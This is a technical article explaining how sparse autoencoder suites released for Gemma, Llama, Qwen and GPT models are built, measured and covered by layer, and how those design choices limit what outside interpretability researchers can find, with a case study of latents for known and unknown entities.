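# Design choices in released sparse autoencoder suites and how they shape outside findings

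## What a sparse autoencoder does and how its quality is measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs, use SAEs to look for the concepts a model represents as it processes text. Training SAEs for every layer of a model takes a lot of computing power, so most outside researchers download a set, or suite, from a developer. Google DeepMind has released two suites, Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, for its open Gemma models. OpenAI has released one for GPT-2 small, an early language model, along with a viewer for an SAE it trained on GPT-4. The decisions a developer makes before training a suite affect what later users can find with it.

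### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each stage, the model represents a token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model that Gemma Scope covers, the vector passed from layer to layer has 2,304 entries. Any information the model has computed about the token must be encoded in vectors like this one.

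Reading such a list one entry at a time, by checking which texts make a single neuron's value large, works badly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic, and we can infer little about what the model is doing from the fact that it is active.

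One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, meaning its own mix of neurons. These directions must overlap, but the overlap does little harm when only a few concepts are present at a time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which one number carries two concepts. The network represents one concept as +1 and the other as −1, so they cancel out only when both are present. If each appears independently on 1% of tokens, that happens on one token in 10,000. Reading positive and negative values separately recovers about 99% of the variance of each concept. Under the hypothesis, an activation vector is approximately a sparse sum, made up of a few concept directions out of a very large number,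 each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present.

This remains a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Two concepts can have perpendicular directions that run diagonally to the neurons, so that every neuron responds to both concepts even though their directions don't overlap. Some concepts may not be single directions. Shi and colleagues discuss evidence that models represent the days of the week and the months in circles, though they note that the interpretation of those circles is contested.

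### The encoder, the decoder and one token

An SAE tries to undo the sum. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of latent activations $f(x)$, and its decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original vector. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write the two steps as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

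Here $W_{enc}$ and $W_{dec}$ are matrices of learned weights, and $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$ are learned offsets. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one direction in the model's activation space, and $W_{dec}$ has many more columns than the activation vector has entries. The activation function $\sigma$ determines which latents are active and how strongly. Suites use different activation functions, and the main options are TopK and JumpReLU.

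Suppose a toy SAE has four latents and its input activation vectors have three entries. The offsets are zero, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and $\sigma$ sets any value below 1 to zero and leaves other values unchanged. The token "Paris" has the activation vector (2, 3, 0.5).

| Latent | Texts that activate it | Direction | Value before $\sigma$ | Value after $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
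| 1 | names of cities | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | text about France | (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | first word of a sentence | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | computer code | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.8 | 0 |

The encoder computes the fourth column by multiplying the activation vector by each direction, entry by entry, and adding up the results. Latent 4, for example, gets 2 × (−0.6) + 3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.8. Two latents pass the cut-off. The decoder adds 2 times the first direction to 3 times the second and returns (2, 3, 0). A researcher would read this as "a city, and something to do with France". The reconstruction error is the 0.5 missing from the last position.

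Training determines whether the SAE keeps that 0.5. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues minimised the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty $\lambda$ for every active latent. In the toy case, activating latent 3 would remove a squared error of 0.25 but add one more $\lambda$ to the loss. If $\lambda$ is above 0.25, the SAE has a lower loss on this token when latent 3 is inactive, even though the 0.5 is present in the model's activation. The SAE's makers choose $\lambda$, and someone who later looks up "Paris" sees only that latent 3 is inactive.

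### Latents and features

The four rows of the table are entries in the SAE's dictionary, so Lieberum and colleagues call them latents. They reserve "feature" for the concepts that the language model itself may represent. Earlier work, including that of Bricken and colleagues, used "feature" for both, which makes older papers easy to misread. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) keep the distinction in *Gemma Scope 2*, but Google's landing page for the suite uses looser language, presenting SAEs as a way to break activations down into "the underlying concepts".

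An SAE's latents can fail to match the model's features without the reconstruction showing it. If the model had a single feature for the French capital, and its direction were two parts of the toy SAE's first direction to three parts of its second, the SAE would rebuild "Paris" exactly as well as before but use two latents for one feature. One latent can also cover several features, and some features may have no latent at all.

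Finding a latent that is active on text about France strictly tells us about the SAE applied to the model. We need further evidence to say that the model represents France as a separate unit. Negative findings are even less reliable. If nobody can find a latent for deception, the model may still have the concept, spread across several latents or left in the reconstruction error.

Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels, which help show how much evidence a given claim needs. At the lowest level, a method can read the feature from the activations better than a guess that ignores them. Higher levels include, in ascending order, recovering the feature's actual direction, replacing the activation with its reconstruction without changing the model's behaviour, and changing the behaviour by editing the feature. At the highest level, an explanation in terms of features correctly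 predicts what the model does in situations the explanation wasn't fitted to. Meeting one level doesn't guarantee meeting those below it; for example, an SAE can preserve a model's behaviour very well even if its directions are wrong.

### Sites, dictionary size and L0

Each SAE is trained on activations from one place in the model. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice. First, the attention sublayer adds information gathered from the current and earlier tokens. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately, reads the updated stream and adds its own output. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in a layer: the attention output (taken just before its last linear step), the MLP output, and the residual stream after the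 MLP has added to it. SAEs at the first two sites decompose what one sublayer contributes, while those on the residual stream decompose everything that has accumulated up to that point.

Gemma 2 2B has 78 sites where an SAE can be trained, three in each of its 26 layers. Each SAE has its own dictionary and numbering, so latent 500 at one site has no particular connection to latent 500 at another.

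The dictionary size, or width, is the number of latents. The toy SAE has four. Those in Gemma Scope range from 16,384 to about a million, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million on GPT-4 activations. Researchers choose the width, so it is not an estimate of how many features the model has, which is unknown.

L0, the usual measure of sparsity, is the average number of latents active on a token. In the toy SAE, two latents were active on "Paris". Suppose the only other token in the data is "Rome", with activation vector (2, 0, −0.5). Only latent 1 passes the cut-off, so the toy SAE's L0 is 1.5. McDougall and colleagues aimed for L0 values between 10 and 150 in Gemma Scope 2. At a width of 16,384 and an L0 of 10, more than 99.9% of the latents are inactive on an average token.

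### Two measures of reconstruction

How much does an SAE lose? The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) answers in terms of the activation vector. It divides the average squared reconstruction error by the error of a very lazy alternative, which ignores the token and always returns the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\text{average of } \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

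In the toy data the SAE misses the last entry by 0.5 on both tokens, a squared error of 0.25 each time. The mean of the two vectors is (2, 1.5, 0), and each token lies at a squared distance of 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5 from it. The FVU is 0.25 / 2.5 = 0.1. An SAE scores 0 if its reconstruction is perfect and 1 if it does no better than predicting the mean. Gao and colleagues report the same ratio as normalized mean squared error. Many other papers give explained variance, which is 1 minus the FVU, or 90% here.

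Delta loss is the increase in a language model's prediction loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation at one site. The experimenter measures it by running the model on ordinary text with and without the replacement. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. Suppose the intact model assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.8 after "The capital of France is", for a loss of 0.22. If the replacement lowers the probability to 0.6, the loss rises to 0.51, so the delta loss on this token is 0.29. The published figure is an average over a large sample. Lieberum and colleagues, who treat delta loss as their main measure of fidelity, used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

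FVU and delta loss can disagree because FVU weights every part of the vector by its size, whether or not later layers use it. In Gemma Scope, SAEs at the three sites have roughly comparable FVU, but delta loss is consistently higher on the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because a single attention or MLP output is usually a small fraction of the stream, so even a large error in it barely affects the rest of the network, while an error in the stream itself reaches every later layer. Delta loss therefore can't be used to compare the quality of an MLP SAE with that of a residual-stream SAE.

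### No ground truth to check against

Neither measure establishes whether the latents correspond to the model's features, which is what most users care about. Nobody has a list of the true features of Gemma 2 or GPT-4 to compare a dictionary with, so good reconstruction from few latents serves as a stand-in. Gao and colleagues point out that this stand-in fails at the extreme. An SAE of unlimited width could assign a latent to every possible activation vector and activate exactly one per token. It would reconstruct every vector perfectly and be as sparse as possible, but it would reveal nothing about the model's structure.

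Experiments on artificial data at realistic settings show that a low fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) does not guarantee a correct dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with the ideal width and sparsity. When some directions were common and others rare, as in real text, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them, including the JumpReLU design that Gemma Scope uses, recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most common. TopK recovered 43%. These percentages should not be carried over to a real model, whose features are presumably correlated and nested in ways that random directions are not. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial data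 with correlations and hierarchy, and Shi and colleagues report that the gap between reconstruction and the quality of the latents appears there too.

Researchers have tried more direct tests, such as checking whether a few latents suffice to classify texts by language or profession, but these have problems too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six evaluations from SAEBench, the most widely used collection. He ran each five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. Some scores varied by only about 0.2% of their mean, while those of one evaluation varied by 16 to 39% at some settings. On SAEs he trained himself, scores on two of the evaluations got worse as training went on, at least at some settings. Reconstruction error separated similar SAEs more clearly than any of the alternatives, although its relevance is in doubt.

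Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had looked for a satisfactory metric of SAE quality and not found one. A year later, Lieberum and colleagues introduced their evaluation of Gemma Scope by stating that there is "no consensus on what constitutes a reliable metric" for an SAE or its latents. Chanin's audit suggests that the situation in 2026 is not much better.

Users mostly cannot vary an SAE's settings to see how their results change. Its makers choose the site, the training text, the activation function, the width and the sparsity penalty before training starts, and the download contains the finished matrices. Changing any of these settings requires retraining, so in practice users pick from the released versions.

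*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), a careful outside study, tests whether the descriptions that language models write for latents still hold when a text changes language, script or wording. The main analysis used Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with 16,384 latents and an L0 between 10 and 20, and the result held at other widths and sparsity levels. But all of those SAEs use the JumpReLU activation function and come from the same makers' training recipe. The researchers therefore also tested a different suite, Llama Scope, and found the same broad pattern. Because Llama Scope was built for a different language model, if the pattern had not held there, the researchers could not have determined from that comparison alone whether the model or the SAEs were responsible.

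## Reading what a released suite contains

Users of a released suite choose among finished SAEs, so they first have to check whether anyone has trained one that suits their question. We can read a suite as a grid whose five dimensions are the language model, the layer, the site within the layer, the width and the L0, with each SAE filling one cell. Most cells are empty because nobody trained an SAE there, so an empty cell is not evidence about the language model.

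### The Gemma Scope grid

Lieberum and colleagues covered three sizes of Gemma 2 unevenly. Gemma 2 2B has SAEs at all three sites in each of its 26 layers, at widths of 16,384 and 65,536. Gemma 2 9B has the same coverage across its 42 layers, at widths of 16,384 and 131,072. Gemma 2 27B has SAEs only on the residual stream, at 3 of its 46 layers (10, 22 and 34), all with a width of 131,072. These are all base models, which have only been pretrained. The suite's one chat model, a version of the 9B trained further to follow instructions, has residual-stream SAEs at three layers.

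Layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model have much denser coverage than the other layers. Their residual-stream SAEs come in seven widths, doubling each time from 16,384 latents to about a million. The million-latent SAEs also exist at two other layers in each model.

These cells add up to 431 SAEs, which fits the "more than 400" that Lieberum and colleagues report for the main release. Lieberum and colleagues also report a total of over 2,000, because they trained most combinations of model, layer, site and width at several levels of sparsity. Google's download page for Gemma 2 27B, *gemma-scope-27b-pt-res*, lists at least six versions of the layer 22 SAE, with average L0 values from 20 to 290.

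The gaps in the suite rule out some ordinary questions. For example, we can't use it to find which attention layers of Gemma 2 27B carry a person's name from one sentence to the next, because it has no SAE on that model's attention output. We would have to study the 9B instead and hope that the answer also holds for the 27B. The last 11 layers of the 27B have no SAE at any site. We can properly study how a concept divides up as the dictionary grows at only one layer of the 2B and one of the 9B, so we mostly can't tell whether the same thing happens in early layers.

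### What it costs to fill a cell

Lieberum and colleagues estimate that the suite took over 20% of the computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-3. They first ran the Gemma models on text and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk (a pebibyte is roughly a million gigabytes). The activations from a single site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens. They then trained the SAEs on the saved activations. They stored the activations because they wanted to train on them repeatedly at different sparsity levels, and they calculated that keeping them for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than running the language model again.

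Training a single SAE takes relatively little compute. For a width of 131,072, Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day. The suite as a whole takes far more compute because it contains hundreds of SAEs, some of them much wider. A million-latent SAE has 64 times as many latents as the smallest ones and was trained on four times as much text, so it needs roughly 256 times as much arithmetic. That is probably why they trained the widest SAEs at only three layers per model.

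### Gemma Scope 2 and its model cards

Gemma Scope 2 fills many of the earlier gaps. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and adapted each SAE to the chat version of the same model. Every layer has SAEs at all three sites, as well as transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input.

Coverage still varies by layer. At most layers, each site has four SAEs: two widths (16,384 and 262,144), each with target L0s of 10 and 100. McDougall and colleagues ran the full sweep at only four layers per model, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through. The SAEs at those layers also come in a width of 65,536, and their target L0s are 10, 50 and 150. The residual stream at those four layers has a million-latent width as well.

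The model cards, which are the descriptions on the download pages, use different labels. McDougall and colleagues list a width of "256k" where the file names have "262k", and both mean 262,144. For sparsity, Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the card for the 4B chat model, groups the SAEs into "small" (an L0 of 10 to 20), "medium" (30 to 60) and "large" (60 to 150), while Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* calls the top category "big" and gives its range as 90 to 150. An author who reports using a "medium" SAE therefore leaves its L0 uncertain by a factor of two. The exact value is in each SAE's configuration file.

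The 4B card also has mistakes that look like leftovers from a template:

- Its sample code requests layer 12 from the full sweep, but the sweep for this model covers layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. Layer 12 belongs to the sweep for the 270M model.
- It lists a folder of cross-layer transcoders, which work across all layers at once. According to both the technical paper and the card's own introduction, these exist only for the 270M and 1B models.
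- One sentence describes the SAEs as trained on the 270M base model.

None of this affects the SAEs themselves, but someone planning a study from the card alone could count on files that don't exist. The grid in the paper is a better guide, and the file list on the download page shows exactly which files exist.

Google's advice on which SAEs to use has more influence on the research done with the suite. On the card, Google recommends medium L0 for most tasks. It also recommends the folders that hold the four-layer sweep, unless the user is tracing circuits through the whole model. Medium-L0 SAEs exist only in that sweep. Users who follow the advice will all study the same four depths, so if published findings about Gemma 3 cluster at 65% or 85% of the way through, we should suspect that the choice of layers caused the clustering before we conclude anything about the model.

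Even an exact L0 depends on the text used to measure it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tested 44 released SAEs, remeasured L0 on Wikipedia articles and reports 38.3 for a Gemma Scope SAE labeled 36 and 76.1 for one labeled 70. These differences are small, but text further from the training data could produce larger ones.

### Suites from other makers

Anyone with enough computing power can train SAEs on a language model whose weights are public. *Llama Scope* (2024) is the main example: a research group with no part in developing Meta's Llama 3.1 8B trained 256 SAEs on it and published the weights and code. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the suite as covering the usual three sites plus transcoders, at two widths, in every layer. Across 32 layers, that accounts for all 256, so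 each combination has only one sparsity level. The paper also lists the training text as SlimPajama, a public dataset, whereas Google trained its Gemma Scope suites on text from its own pretraining mix. An outsider could therefore retrain a Llama Scope SAE with one setting changed, but could only approximate the same experiment for Gemma Scope.

Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, has produced two suites. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the company's Qwen Team, covers seven models in the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. It has 544 SAEs, counting each layer separately, and they cover every layer but only the residual stream. Six of the seven models are base models, and the seventh is the chat version of Qwen3.5-27B.

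For the suite's two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, the narrow SAEs all have an L0 of 50 and the wide ones an L0 of 100. If a latent appears in the wide SAE but not in the narrow one, we can't tell whether width or sparsity made the difference, because the suite has no narrow SAEs with an L0 of 100 or wide ones with an L0 of 50 for these models.

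The second suite, Qwen3-Instruct SAE, comes from He and colleagues at Alibaba and the Beijing Institute of Technology. It covers chat models and adds the attention and MLP sites for the two smaller ones. The team had not released the weights when the paper came out, but promised them "in the coming months". They report using latent 10661 at layer 18 to steer Qwen3-1.7B towards refusing requests, but outsiders cannot load that latent until the weights are released. For Qwen3-8B, they trained SAEs only on layers 0 to 8, so neither Alibaba suite covers that chat model's later layers.

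| Suite | Language models | Layers and sites | Widths | Sparsity levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, base | every layer, three sites | 16K, and 65K (2B) or 131K (9B) | several |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 27B, base | layers 10, 22 and 34, residual stream | 131K | several |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, five sizes, base and chat | every layer, three sites | 16K, 262K | L0 of 10, 100 |
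| Gemma Scope 2 | the same | four layers, three sites | 16K, 65K, 262K; 1M on the residual stream | L0 of 10, 50, 150 |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B, base | every layer, three sites | 32K, 128K | one |
| Qwen-Scope | five dense models, one of them chat | every layer, residual stream | 32K, 64K or 80K, by model | L0 of 50, 100 |
| Qwen-Scope | two mixture-of-experts models, base | every layer, residual stream | 32K, 128K | L0 of 50 at 32K, 100 at 128K |
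| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, chat | every layer, three sites | 16K; also 65K for 1.7B | L0 of 80; also 160 for 1.7B |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 8B, chat | layers 0 to 8, residual stream | 65K | L0 of 160 |

A table like this one is useful for ruling suites out, but it doesn't show differences in what the labels mean. He and colleagues take the attention output after the sublayer's last linear step, while Lieberum and colleagues take it before. Layer numbers can also differ by one. *Qwen-Scope* numbers the layers of Qwen3.5-27B from 1 to 64, but Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b*, which lists the SAEs that users can load with the SAELens library, starts at layer 0. Comparisons can also contain errors. In their overview of suites, He and colleagues give Gemma Scope 2 a width of 128K, which McDougall and colleagues don't list, and leave out the million-latent SAEs.

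Some releases contain a single SAE, trained at one layer with one width and sparsity level. The interpretability company Goodfire released one for each of two Llama chat models. *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-SAE-l19* covers layer 19 and has an L0 of 91, and *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* covers layer 50 and has an L0 of 121. The second lets outsiders study the internals of a model far larger than any in the table. But if they find no latent for a concept, they have no other layer, width or sparsity level from Goodfire to try.

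Individual researchers have released SAEs that other suites lack. *a bunch of matryoshka saes* provides residual-stream SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Gemma 3 1B, each with one dictionary trained to work at several nested widths. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* covers the 31B model of the newer Gemma 4 family.

Licences also vary. Google publishes both of its suites under CC-BY-4.0, which lets anyone reuse and alter the SAEs as long as they give credit. Lieberum and colleagues note that the Gemma 2 models have a different, custom licence, and most uses of the SAEs require the model. Goodfire's SAEs fall under Meta's licences for the corresponding Llama models. Qwen specifies its own licence on a model card for one of the Qwen-Scope SAEs. These differences will rarely matter for academic work, but a company building a product on an SAE should read the licences for both the SAE and the model.

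### What a viewer allows

OpenAI's releases differ in kind. For GPT-2 small, users can download and run the SAEs, but they must prepare the activations first. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes subtracting each vector's mean, normalizing the vector, and then subtracting the decoder's offset. Gemma Scope doesn't need this preparation because Lieberum and colleagues built the scaling into the finished weights. Someone who switches between the suites and forgets this step will still get latent activations, but they will be wrong.

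For GPT-4, OpenAI published only a viewer, a website that displays texts on which a chosen latent was active. Outsiders can't download the 16-million-latent SAE behind it.

A viewer allows some checking. If someone claims that a latent represents France, we can read the displayed texts and see whether they are about France, Europe more generally, or two unrelated things. That can be enough to refute the description, but confirming it is much harder because we can't submit our own text. The viewer displays only texts where the latent was active, so it would look the same even if the latent were inactive on half of all passages about France. We also can't measure L0, FVU or delta loss, or change a latent's activation to see how GPT-4's output responds. And failing to find a latent for deception among the displayed examples is hardly evidence that the SAE has none.

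If the GPT-4 SAE's weights were published, outsiders could compare the directions of its latents with one another, but they would have no activations to feed into it, since OpenAI keeps GPT-4's weights private. But OpenAI has released the weights of gpt-oss-20b, and Neuronpedia's *fall update* announced support for SAEs that the interpretability researcher Andy Arditi trained on that model.

### Neuronpedia as the usual way in

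Most users first look at a suite on Neuronpedia, a website created by the former Apple engineer Johnny Lin. According to Neuronpedia, users can search over 50 million latents and other vectors, by the meaning of the descriptions or by running their own text through a model. They can also see a latent's activations on new text and use latents to steer some models.

These functions aren't available for every suite. Live inference is switched off on Neuronpedia's *Qwen3.5-27B* page, so visitors can only browse the Qwen-Scope latents and read stored examples. Testing a latent on new text requires downloading the SAE and running it with the model.

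The page for an individual SAE also needs careful reading. Neuronpedia's page for *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* gives the model's prediction loss as 2.94 without the SAE and 3.05 with it, a delta loss of 0.11. It also gives a score of 0.99, which compares using the SAE with ablating (knocking out) the activation at that site. Ablation raises the loss to 12.44, and the SAE avoids (12.44 − 3.05) / (12.44 − 2.94), or about 99%, of that increase. Because ablation raises the loss so much, almost any reasonable reconstruction would score highly.

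The same page lists the dataset as the Pile, a public collection of text. Lieberum and colleagues trained the SAE on text from the pretraining mix of the first Gemma models, so this entry presumably refers to the text Neuronpedia used. A user could mistake it for the SAE's training text.

### An example: a late layer of Gemma 3 27B

Suppose we want to know what the chat version of Gemma 3 27B represents about itself, late in the network, when a user asks what it is. The full sweep for this model covers layers 16, 31, 40 and 53, so layer 53 is the obvious place to begin. Going by the grid that McDougall and colleagues give, the sweep offers the following at that layer:

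- on the residual stream, 12 SAEs (four widths at three L0 targets);
- on the attention output, nine SAEs (three widths at three L0 targets);
- on the MLP output, another nine.

The base model has a matching set, so we could also ask whether a latent was there before the chat training.

Neuronpedia has two machine-written explanations for latent 11025 in the residual-stream SAE with 262,144 latents and medium L0. One is "public model availability"; the other is narrower and mentions Gemma specifically. They differ on whether the latent should activate on a passage about the availability of another model, such as Llama. The stored examples may not show which explanation is right, because they come from two collections of chatbot conversations, in which Gemma may be discussed in only a few ways. If we download the SAE, we can write such a passage and check whether the latent activates on it.

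Layer 59 has far fewer SAEs to choose from. Each site there has four, none at medium L0 or with a width of 65,536 or a million. We therefore couldn't repeat the layer 53 analysis with the same settings, and if latent 11025 had no counterpart at layer 59, the change in sparsity might be the reason. A fairer comparison would use the smaller set that covers every layer, because it has the same widths and L0 targets at layers 53 and 59, but that set doesn't include the medium L0 that Google recommends.

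We might also look for a similar latent in SAEs from other makers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Gemma-3-27b-it* is a separate release of nine SAEs for the same chat model, with a different activation function, and includes some at layer 45 with 16,384 latents. Finding a similar latent there, despite the different makers, activation function, width and layer, would be fairly good evidence that it reflects something in the model. If we found none, we wouldn't know which of the four differences was responsible.

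## Choosing the layer, the site and the model version

An SAE can capture only what is present in the activations it was trained on. An SAE trained on the residual stream after layer 5, for example, cannot capture anything the model computes in layer 6 or later, and an SAE trained on an MLP output receives only what that sublayer adds. The training text also limits what an SAE learns. If the text contains no Finnish, training does not push the SAE to learn a latent for a Finnish word ending, even if the model represents that ending.

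These cases look the same to a user who searches for a latent and doesn't find it. To tell them apart, the user needs to know where in the model the makers collected activations and on what text.

### One layer or every layer

For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at a single layer, five-sixths of the way through the network. They wanted a layer near the end, where the stream should contain many features, but before it became specialized for predicting the next token. In GPT-2 small they chose layer 8, three-quarters of the way through, after early SAEs on the last layer gave worse results.

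"Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" also compared the layers of GPT-2 small, using SAEs with 32,768 latents and 32 active on each token. No layer was best on every measure. Latents from early layers were easier to explain as simple patterns of tokens. Latents from later layers were better at classifying texts by properties such as sentiment, and removing one of them affected a smaller share of the words the model might predict next. The GPT-4 viewer shows latents from a late layer, so the choice of layer influences what kind of concept people see there. Someone who compared those latents with ones from an early layer of Gemma 2 might conclude that GPT-4 has more abstract concepts, when the difference in depth could explain the contrast.

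Lieberum and colleagues covered every layer and site of their two smaller models to support circuit analysis, which traces the intermediate steps between a prompt and a model's answer. They suggest that we may need it to explain what larger models do during chain of thought, when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Most earlier SAEs for modern models had covered the residual stream at one layer. That is enough to list concepts a model represents at that layer, but not to find where they come from or which later components use them.

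### An example: recognizing a name

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), a study of hallucination, illustrates what full coverage makes possible. The four researchers, two of whom had also helped to build Gemma Scope, looked for latents that indicate whether a model recognizes the person or thing a question is about. They took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, at least 7,000 of each, from Wikidata, a public database. They then had Gemma 2 2B and 9B fill in facts about each one, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

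Next, they ran the base models on prompts containing these names and recorded which latents were active on the last token of each name, using Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAEs at every layer. They scored each latent by the difference between two shares:

$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

Here $f^{\text{known}}$ is the share of known names on which the latent was active, and $f^{\text{unknown}}$ is the same share for unknown names. A latent active on 70% of known names and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.6. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for detecting unknown names. To find general latents, they ranked each latent by its lowest score across the four types, so a latent that worked only for films would rank low. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of tokens from ordinary text.

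Ferrando and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 2B, the scores of the best latents rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The most general latents were also in the middle layers. The top latent for known names was active on "Michael Jordan", and the top one for unknown names on "Michael Joordan". They then tested the latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In the 2B model, the unknown-name latent was active on 53% of the songs and the known-name latent on 6%. The separation was weaker in the 9B model, at 55% and 22%.

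On a large sample of web text, Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between the latents' activations and the probability the model had assigned to the token. This suggests that the latents aren't simply tracking how predictable each token is, which could have produced similar scores because famous names are easier to predict.

A latent that separates known from unknown names might still play no part in what the model does. To test this, Ferrando and colleagues turned to the chat models, which sometimes decline to answer when they lack the information. They steered the models, meaning that they added a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the residual stream, while asking 100 questions about unknown names:

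- Steering the 2B chat model with the unknown-name latent made it refuse almost every time.
- Steering with the known-name latent reduced refusals slightly. In one case, the model had declined to answer a question about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, and after steering it invented an answer.
- Editing the model's weights so that no component could write in the unknown-name direction reduced refusals substantially.

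The added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream, large enough to disrupt a model in many ways, so the researchers repeated the steering with ten random latents at the same layer and strength for comparison. The weight edit is also useful evidence because it removes something from the model rather than adding a large vector.

They also traced part of the mechanism. Each attention sublayer has several heads, which move information between tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, one head in layer 18 and another in layer 20 extract facts from a name and pass them to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, for example, both heads promote the word "Clippers", one of his teams. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-name latent lowered their attention even to known names, and steering with the known-name latent raised it.

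An SAE at OpenAI's preferred depth, five-sixths of the way through the model, would not have been enough for this. In Gemma 2 2B, that is around layer 21. A latent for unknown names would probably still have appeared there, because the separation scores level off after the peak. But layer 21 comes after both heads, so steering there could not have affected them. The researchers also couldn't have seen that the distinction is already present by the middle of the network.

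The results in other models were weaker. In the 9B model, steering with the top unknown-name latent lowered attention to the name significantly more than steering with a random latent in only one of ten comparisons. The second-ranked latent did so in nine. The latent that best detects a property therefore does not always have the most influence on the model. Ferrando and colleagues also repeated the study on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope. The best latents were again in the middle layers, and steering with the unknown-name latent again increased refusals, but steering with the known-name latent did not reduce them.

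The layer curve is hard to interpret because each point comes from a different SAE, and the researchers used whichever sparsity level was the default at that layer. Low scores in early layers could mean that the model hasn't recognized the name yet, or that the SAEs there are bad at picking it up. The Llama result shows a similar curve with a different model and suite, so the pattern is less likely to be an accident of Gemma Scope, but SAEs in general could still be weak at early layers.

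In the last part of the study, Ferrando and colleagues looked for latents in chat models that predict a wrong answer before the model gives it. Gaps in Gemma Scope determined which models and layers they studied. Gemma Scope has no SAEs for the 2B chat model, so they used another researcher's SAE for one layer of an older model, the chat version of the first Gemma 2B. Its best latent separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 73.2, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The latent was also active on text about undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. They had SAEs for three layers of the 9B chat model and found similar latents. Three layers are too few to draw a curve like the one for the base model, so it is still unknown where this kind of uncertainty first appears.

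### Concepts that span several layers

An SAE at every layer still treats each layer separately, while a model's concepts can span several. There are two ways this can happen.

Once a layer has written something to the residual stream, later layers may leave it there, and the SAE at each of those layers can learn its own latent for it. When McDougall and colleagues combined latents from single-layer SAEs to initialize larger, multi-layer models, they kept picking latents from different layers that represented more or less the same concept, and had to develop a method for skipping the duplicates. Adding up latents across a suite therefore overstates how many concepts it contains.

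The second is cross-layer superposition, in which several layers each produce part of one feature. Suppose the MLPs in layers 8, 9 and 10 each add 0.8 in the same direction, and that every SAE ignores values below 1, like the toy SAE for "Paris". The SAEs on the three MLP outputs then have no active latents. The residual-stream SAE after layer 9 receives 1.6 and does have one, so the concept seems to appear at layer 9 without any MLP having produced it. Real SAEs learn a separate cut-off for each latent, so they would rarely miss a concept this completely, but we could easily attribute a feature to one layer when three layers produced it.

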